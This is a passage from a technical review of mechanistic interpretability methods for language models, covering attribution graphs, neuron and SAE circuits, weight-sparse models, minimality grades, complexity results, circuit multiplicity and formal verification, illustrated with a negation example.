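Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model at the time. When they replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors can compound from layer to layer, and a replacement that disagrees with the model this often cannot be treated as a copy of it.

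### From one prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues deal with the errors by studying one prompt at a time. The result is an attribution graph, which they build as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features, on the order of a hundred per token.
2. They build a version of the model for this prompt alone. Transcoder features replace the MLP blocks, and "error nodes" supply the difference between the predicted and true outputs. The attention weights and the factors that normalise the residual stream stay fixed at their recorded values.
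3. They compute the edges. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%.
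5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones together.
6. They change some of those features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The version built in step 2 reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes add back everything the transcoder missed, so the evidence for the mechanism has to come from the interventions in step 6. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects of these interventions generally agreed with the graphs in direction, with some deviations.

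Their worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter, and these activate others that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly changes where the heads attend. The graph omits this effect because step 2 holds the attention weights fixed.

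This is a serious limitation for negation, and relevance patching has it too. The graph can show that a head moved information from "no" to "pneumonia", but not why the head attended to "no". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

Anthropic released an open-source version in May 2025. The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and can also be used without programming on the website Neuronpedia. The library needs a model, a set of transcoders trained on that model, and one prompt. By default it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. For the pneumonia prompt, it would be better to trace the logit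 of "absent" minus the logit of "present", which the library supports.

The library needs no counterfactual prompt, so the graph also covers more than negation, as an IBCircuit search does. A researcher could build a second graph for the prompt with "clear" and look for features that appear only in the first graph. They could then set one of those features to zero on the clean prompt. If the feature carries the negation, the logit difference should fall.

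Other groups have since used the method on small open models, with mixed results. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues write that in many cases too many error nodes prevent them from tracing the important circuits. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, a claim about negation would need graphs of many prompts, not just one about pneumonia.

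### Plain neurons

Training a transcoder takes substantial computing resources. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, though most researchers work with smaller buffers. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenged the assumption that this training is necessary.

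The researchers, from Transluce and Stanford, studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A clean prompt might be "The parents" and its counterfactual "The parent". The score was the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They used four sentence types, with 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The units were either SAE features or plain dimensions of the model's vectors, taken from several places in the model. The researchers ranked these units, kept the top $k$, and replaced the rest with their average values.

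An MLP block computes thousands of neuron activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons used the entries of that output vector as "neurons", but circuits built from the activations before the mixing were about 100 times smaller. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear function applied separately to each activation, which favours aligning concepts with individual neurons. The mixed output has no such preferred directions.

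When relevance patching was used to rank the units, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness, even though the comparison favoured the SAEs by allowing their error terms to be included as extra nodes.

Two hundred neurons are a small share of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, but the full circuit is larger, because the ablation applied only to MLP neurons and left all the attention heads running. The indirect-object study did the reverse, searching the heads and leaving the MLP blocks in place. When the researchers pruned connections as well, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

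They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. These results are good evidence that neurons can carry readable intermediate steps. But the researchers chose the 23 by hand, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

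### Do learned features find concepts better?

The MIB benchmark tests features differently from circuits. A researcher proposes a variable the model might compute, such as "is this finding negated?", and looks for the part of a vector that holds it. They then copy only that part from the "no" run into the "clear" run. If they have found the variable, the answer should change to "absent", while other properties of the prompt stay the same.

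Mueller and colleagues ran this test on other variables, mostly using vectors from the residual stream. For plain dimensions and SAE features, they trained a mask to select the best subset. They also tried distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions specifically for the proposed variable. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

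| Variable | Model | DAS | Plain dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carrying the one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
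| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |

SAE features did no better than plain dimensions in any of these tests, and often did worse. DAS usually beat both, so directions that combine several plain dimensions do seem useful, but the SAEs had not learned the ones needed for these variables.

Mueller and colleagues call the plain dimensions "neurons", but most of them are entries of the residual stream. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the MLP neurons in the January 2026 study, although learned features had no advantage in either study.

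Defenders of SAEs can reply that the test starts from a variable someone has already thought of. Lindsey and colleagues value SAEs and transcoders mainly as a source of hypotheses, because mechanisms are often hard to guess in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend ordinary supervised methods when the target is known, and see the best case for an SAE in exploratory work where one set of features can serve many questions. This defence is fair, but it offers little support for using SAEs on negation, where the researcher knows the variable from the start.

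DAS also calls for caution, because a high score does not guarantee that it has found the model's own mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which patching a direction changed the answer through a route that the model did not normally use. Half of the direction tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other half affected the output but was normally inactive. DAS could find such a direction because it is trained to make swaps succeed.

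### One question or a whole task

Attribution graphs explain one prompt, while most circuits describe a whole task. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for single-prompt circuits without transcoders, using the original model's heads, MLP blocks and edges.

Finding a circuit is harder with one prompt than with a dataset. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges recovered about 65% of the model's performance when EAP-IG averaged its scores over the dataset, but less than 50% when it used a single sentence. Averaging lowers the scores of edges that rank highly on one prompt by chance. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of the edges in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to beat a random selection.

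Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit found on a question failed, one found on a paraphrase sometimes worked, so they generated many candidate circuits for each question and kept the best. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's edges (about 5,000) then recovered roughly 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

They also had to change the score, because the usual faithfulness $f$ jumped around on single questions. In one case, the full model scored −0.04, the counterfactual run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, giving a faithfulness of 2.15. Their replacement can be written as

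$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - f|,\, 1\big)$$

Normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) always lies between 0 and 1 and penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. The circuit with a faithfulness of 2.15 gets a 0. But the formula still divides by the gap between the two runs, so a modest deviation can look like complete failure when the gap is small.

Choosing the best of many candidates on one question also makes it easier to match the score by luck. "Smallest" is a much weaker claim on one question because a circuit for a single pneumonia prompt only has to produce "absent". A circuit for the task would also have to handle "There is no effusion but clear pneumonia".

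### Models trained to have small circuits

While the methods above analyse existing models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models to be easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

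Sparse models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, a learned mask removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. A node was a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

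One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. The first MLP block computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the prompt, where it determines the closing mark.

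Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers used the circuit to predict a new failure and then observed it in the full model.

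Making a model of a given size sparser makes it worse at predicting text, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

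Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning method could also produce circuits for things the model does not do. In one test, the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model would not be expected to follow this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

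Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when the genders matched. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

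Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. A search that can delete any of thousands of nodes may find a combination of deletions whose side effects happen to produce the right answer, and rewarding smaller circuits makes this more likely. Drori had also switched from mean to zero ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the larger circuits from mean ablation were more faithful.

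In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing a task. For each sampled MLP weight, a language model wrote a rule describing where in a text the weight mattered. A good rule had to pass two tests on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from deleting it, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. Over ten further samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, against 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Those two models differ in much besides sparsity, so a fairer comparison is between Drori's sparse and ordinary models, which share an architecture. There the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights easier to interpret, though most still have no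 short description.

### What "smallest" counts

Circuit sizes in this literature are reported in different units, so the counts can't be compared directly. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads, which together contain about 5.1 million weights, since each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight.

| Unit | Reported size | What the number leaves out |
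|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, indirect objects | 26 heads | The MLP blocks, and what each head carries |
| MLP neurons, subject–verb agreement | About 200 neurons | The attention heads, and the edges between the neurons |
| Transcoder features, one prompt | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning | The causes of the errors and of the attention patterns, and the millions of features in the transcoder |
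| Edges, one exam question | About 5,000 edges | Whether the circuit works on any other question |
| Single weights in a sparse model | 9 edges | The cost of training a new model, and whether ordinary models work the same way |

Mueller and colleagues propose a partial conversion that puts components and parts of components on one scale. If a circuit includes one of the 768 entries in a component's output vector, that entry counts as 1/768 of each of the component's outgoing edges in the circuit. The conversion does not account for the size of a learned dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one negation feature into several, which would make the circuit look bigger even though the model had not changed.

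For the pneumonia prompts, heads are a sensible starting unit because attention has to combine information from the cue and the disease. Neurons or features can then help explain what information the important heads and blocks carry. The researcher should report how many nodes and edges the circuit has, and list everything that kept running outside it.

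## Checking that the circuit is necessary, smallest and unique

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each carry the information about "no" to the end of the pneumonia prompt, and the model needs only one of them to answer "absent". With both heads intact, the logit difference is 4.0. It stays at 4.0 if only one head is set to its counterfactual value, and falls to −3.0 if both are.

The search algorithms handle such duplicates badly. EAP drops both heads because replacing either one alone changes nothing, and ACDC keeps only the one it tests last.

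{A} and {B} are both faithful, and neither can get any smaller. Only {A, B} is complete, but it isn't minimal in the simple sense, because deleting either head leaves a faithful circuit. In their study of indirect objects, Wang and colleagues resolved this conflict by counting a head as necessary if deleting it affects performance once some other heads are gone. Each head passes this test when the other is gone, so {A, B} counts as both complete and minimal. But this definition has odd consequences. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed circuits that pass all three of Wang and colleagues' tests even though a smaller circuit also passes them. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when a component is removed.

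A common check on completeness is to delete the circuit from the full model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Deleting {A} leaves the score at 4.0, so {A} is incomplete. Deleting {A, B} lowers the score to −3.0.

The check can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose heads A and B both feed the same MLP block, M, which raises the logit of "absent". Deleting {A, M} destroys the behaviour because M is gone, so the test doesn't reveal B. The researcher needs a second test, which deletes A but leaves M in place, to find that another head does the same job.

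### Finding duplicates and backups

Restoring clean values in a counterfactual run exposes both heads, because restoring either A or B takes the score from −3.0 to 4.0. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a method on this difference. They sort the edges into a component by how they combine:

- In an AND gate, the component needs all of its inputs.
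- In an OR gate, it needs any one of them, as with A and B.
- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the effect.

The same search runs twice, once inserting counterfactual values and once restoring clean ones, and each run produces a circuit with the same number of edges. Edges found only in the first circuit belong to AND gates, those found only in the second belong to OR gates, and those found in both belong to ADDER gates.

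To check the gate labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Removing one edge of an OR gate hardly changed the model's predictions. With AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two, and with ADDER gates, removing the second edge did a lot more damage. They found that OR gates usually link backup paths for one function, while AND gates connect different functions that the model needs together.

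With ACDC, the labelling rule can mislabel an OR edge as an ADDER edge. When ACDC inserts counterfactual values, it still keeps one edge of each OR gate, so that edge appears in both circuits, as an ADDER edge would. Removing the edges one at a time and then together is a safer way to tell the two gates apart.

Unlike A and B, many real backups, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, do little until the main head is ablated. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect. A head that writes almost nothing in the clean run has almost nothing to restore, so searching in both directions may still miss it. To find it, the researcher has to ablate the main heads and then search again.

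### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of six parts with the exclusive-or operation $\oplus$, under which two equal values cancel:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

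The whole network outputs $x_2$, and a circuit is faithful if its parts combine to $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | All six parts: removing $v_1$ breaks the circuit, but removing $v_6$ does not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
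| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early, as the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ shows. Removing only $v_2$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which is wrong, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $x_2$, which is correct. The equivalent in a language model would be two heads with equal and opposite effects on the answer "absent". The circuit would still work with both heads removed, but not with only one removed.

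Even the strongest grade does not make a circuit unique. In the pneumonia example, {A} and {B} are both cardinally minimal.

Hadad and colleagues also proved that a single greedy pass through the components, as in ACDC, is guaranteed only to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point along the way. They also showed that repeating the pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. For Pythia-410M, which has 80,581 edges, a single pass takes one test per edge, while the repeated version could take about 6.5 billion tests.

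By contrast, finding just a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 17 tests. Removing all the components one by one, in any order, turns a working model into one that doesn't work, so at least one removal must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a component by repeatedly halving the part of the order where it could be.

These procedures are guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit only if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case a single greedy pass is enough. Language models don't generally satisfy this condition, because adding a component that opposes the right answer, such as a negative name mover in GPT-2 small, can make a faithful circuit unfaithful.

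Under the same condition, a researcher can prove that a circuit is the smallest by using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Here {A, B} is a blocking set, so every faithful circuit must contain A or B. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. If the researcher lists only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest collection that includes a member of each listed set is still a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components in small image classifiers. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as this lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists.

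### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

There are mathematical reasons to doubt that a fast, general algorithm could avoid these problems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network used in a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated single neurons as the components. They asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

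Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem even harder. A circuit can match the model on a test set but fail on other inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues say this is partly why some explanations of networks turn out to be illusions.

The problem stays hard even if the network has only a few layers, or if a circuit close to the smallest size is good enough. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out five kinds of efficient approximation. They also proved that a version based on activation patching is hard, as is finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had earlier proved that, in abstract models of biological circuits, even finding a sufficient set of neurons within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size is intractable.

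Quasi-minimal circuits, however, are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains why ACDC sometimes returns interesting circuits, why those circuits can contain unnecessary parts, and why ACDC's performance varies so much between tasks and settings.

They also show that testing whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a set of components is hard in general but feasible when the set is small. This is useful for studying backups because the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small have only 2,048 combinations, so a researcher could test them all.

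These are worst-case results, and a trained model might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The results don't rule out finding the smallest negation circuit in a particular model. But finding a circuit quickly doesn't show that it is the smallest, and the researcher would need separate evidence for that.

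### Many circuits in toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested whether circuits are unique. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every possible explanation. One network that computed exclusive-or contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

Choosing one of those circuits would not have settled the explanation either, because a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network led to the same problem, since several algorithms matched the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the model.

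That might be enough for an engineer who only wants to change how a model handles "no", but it is less satisfactory for someone who needs to know which heads to monitor, because two equally good circuits could contain different heads.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In a June 2026 study, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models. They reused the random-word copying task from their comparison of ACDC with EAP-IG and varied only how common the words were in the models' training text.

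They divided the words into four frequency bands, with 703 lowercase words of matched length in each, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They then ran ACDC three times per condition, with newly sampled words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges across the two. In all five models, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. From the edge lists alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

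To test this interpretation, the team started with the core, meaning the edges common to all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The ratio of the two gains is the transfer efficiency:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band's own prompts}}$$

A value of 1 means that the edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they are specialised.

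| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on others | TE | Accuracy kept by the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.81 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.93 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.96 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.97 | 14% |

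The "specialised" edges helped other bands almost as much as their own, while the same number of random edges added at most 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialisation*, meaning that the circuits look different but appear to do the same thing.

The last column shows the core's accuracy as a share of the full circuit's. In the largest model, the core is too small to do the task. But the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. The core also contains most of the familiar copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads.

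Repeated runs on the same band gave similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs, but each circuit worked about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. Of the edges found in only one band, 87–93% appeared in just one of the three runs, so most of them look like accidents of the search.

The team also tested the full models without relying on the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

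### How strong the evidence is

Circuits kept a small accuracy advantage on their own band, between 0.016 and 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to counterfactual ablation, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. But the larger models scored close to zero under zero ablation, leaving almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than under counterfactual ablation. A little real specialisation therefore seems possible.

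A method that never detects specialisation would also produce these results, so the team built a case where specialisation exists. They trained ten small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Six models learned both rules, and a separate ablation test showed that they used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for answering from the table.

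In these six models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. Average overlap was 0.21 between circuits for different rules and 0.79 between circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control is encouraging for negation, where one word also decides which answer is right, but the models were tiny and the researchers designed the task to separate the two mechanisms.

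A replication on subject–verb agreement produced 75 more circuits, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 for the three length-matched bands. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, so the earlier pattern seems specific to the copying task.

The same study shows how easily a lenient test can hide missing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the core had an accuracy of about 12% with only its own edges and about 97% with every outgoing edge of its components, which is the 85-point gain mentioned earlier. A researcher using the lenient test would have concluded that the core was nearly sufficient. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points.

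Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three possible explanations for why so many circuits work. The search may be unstable, many small subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits in combination, as in the example with A and B.

Deleting any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero. Each circuit therefore contained something the model needs, probably much of it in the shared core, but this doesn't show that the model needed every edge in the circuit.

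### When circuits are not interchangeable

*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), however, varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The June study kept its main method fixed and varied the input words, so the two findings are compatible: the analyst's decisions can change a circuit in substance even if the differences caused by sampling noise are harmless. The August study also covers explanations that companies file with regulators, where a reader may see only one of the possible circuits.

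How often alternative circuits exist may depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in real models to see whether separate parts of a group could each produce the behaviour alone. Alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. If this holds for negation, negated prompts are likely to have many alternative circuits, since the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested chose between the two answers at close to chance.

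Some differences between circuits correspond to differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ablated edges one at a time and ranked them by their effect. Combinations with similar rankings formed about five families, including one for problems with the longer number first and another for problems with it second.

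A model that had fully learned addition would be as accurate on 8-digit plus 2-digit problems as on 2-digit plus 8-digit ones. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders, so the rankings had separated problems on which its performance really differs.

Sun's number of families depends on how strongly two rankings must correlate to count as a match. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family, and most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79. Ranking edges by single ablations also misses duplicates like A and B. For negation, comparing the rankings for cues such as "no", "denies" and "without" could help the researcher decide which cues to pool. The researcher would then need to test each cue's circuit on the other cues, because the June study found that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism.

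*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces informal judgement with statistical tests of three claims: that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it is minimal. It applies the tests to six circuits from earlier papers. The circuits hard-coded into a model met the ideal standard, which shows that it is achievable, while those discovered in trained transformers met it to varying degrees.

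### Proofs about circuits

All the evidence so far comes from testing particular prompts, and a circuit could still fail on an untested one. Hadad and colleagues used neural network verification software to cover infinitely many inputs at once. They gave the full model and the circuit the same input and used the software to try to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than a set amount. Each proof covers a given image and every altered version of it within a fixed distance.

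One study compared ordinary greedy pruning, which tests only sampled images, with pruning that removes a component only if the proof still holds without it. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other data.

| Data | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Robust, ordinary | Robust, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
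| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 180 s |

The certified circuits had only one to three more components on average, but finding them took far longer than ordinary pruning, which took less than a second. A second set of proofs covered the values that replace ablated components. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation held up across the whole range of these values in only 33% to 63% of cases, while the certified circuits held up in all cases.

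These models are far smaller than a language model, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. Text also can't be changed gradually in the way a photograph can be made slightly brighter. Changing "no" to "clear" is not a small change, and the points between the two words don't correspond to any text. The proofs about replacement values seem more relevant to negation, because the choice of ablation matters in language models too.

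Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied formal checks to a model of GPT-2's size. The two tasks were to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani first searched for circuits that gave the correct answer on every prompt, then tested each on new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts. The next, selected on more data, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 of its test prompts, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads.

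For quotation marks, a 17-edge circuit was right in 511 of 512 cases. The two tasks require the same steps with different symbols, so how easy it is to find a small circuit for one is a poor guide to the other. For the same reason, a neat circuit for "no" would not imply a neat circuit for "denies".

Somani then changed the model to make verification possible. The changes included removing the normalisation steps, replacing the attention patterns of selected heads with short symbolic programs, and retraining only the parts of those heads that read and write information. The resulting circuit has three edges, running from the tokens through the first MLP block and one programmed head to the logits. Exact arithmetic established four properties of it on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

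- It chooses the right quotation mark on every prompt.
- Its choice doesn't depend on irrelevant parts of the text.
- Removing any of the three edges changes the answer on 640 prompts.
- Changing every entry of the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never changes the answer.

Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the first property. The last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many possible changes. The certificate applies to the altered model and the listed prompts. It does not show whether the original model used a three-edge circuit, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani also did not prove that a smaller circuit is impossible.

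The full model also had another route to the right answer. Before installing the programs, Somani ablated both of the heads originally selected for the task, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Each edge is provably necessary within the circuit, but the full model can almost always answer correctly without the head the circuit depends on.

### A checklist for a claimed minimal circuit

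Before accepting that someone has found the minimal circuit for negation, a reader should look for the following:

1. The claim specifies the components, the ablation and the grade of minimality. "Smallest" requires a proof or a matching lower bound. Testing each component once supports only "no single component can go".
2. The faithfulness test keeps only the selected edges, and the study lists everything else that stayed switched on, such as MLP blocks.
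3. The circuit works on diseases, templates and cues that the search never used, and it reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.
4. Deleting the circuit from the full model removes the response to "no". The researchers repeat this test with the late, shared components left in place, so that those components can't hide a missing head.
5. The researchers ablate the most important heads and search again for backups. If they find any, they either add them to the circuit or say plainly that it is sufficient but incomplete.
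6. They test removals in pairs as well as singly. A 26-head circuit has only 325 pairs.
7. They repeat the search at least three times on fresh samples, or five times for models with a billion parameters or more, and report which edges recur in most runs.
8. If two cues give different circuits, the researchers test each circuit on the other cue's prompts before claiming separate mechanisms. They also show that their method can detect separate mechanisms where these are known to exist.
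9. They repeat the search with another ablation and another algorithm, and publish the circuits that disagree.
10. Any formal proof states which model it covers, which inputs, and which property. A proof about a modified model is not evidence about the original until someone has tested the original as well.

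## What circuit studies of negation have found

Nobody seems to have isolated a minimal circuit for negation yet. Studies published in 2026 have located layers, attention heads and neurons that affect how models handle "not", but propose two different mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, such as "not an amphibian", and promote words that fit it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models weaken their recall of the original answer and fall back on a default alternative. The two teams also disagree about why models often get negated prompts wrong.

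### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

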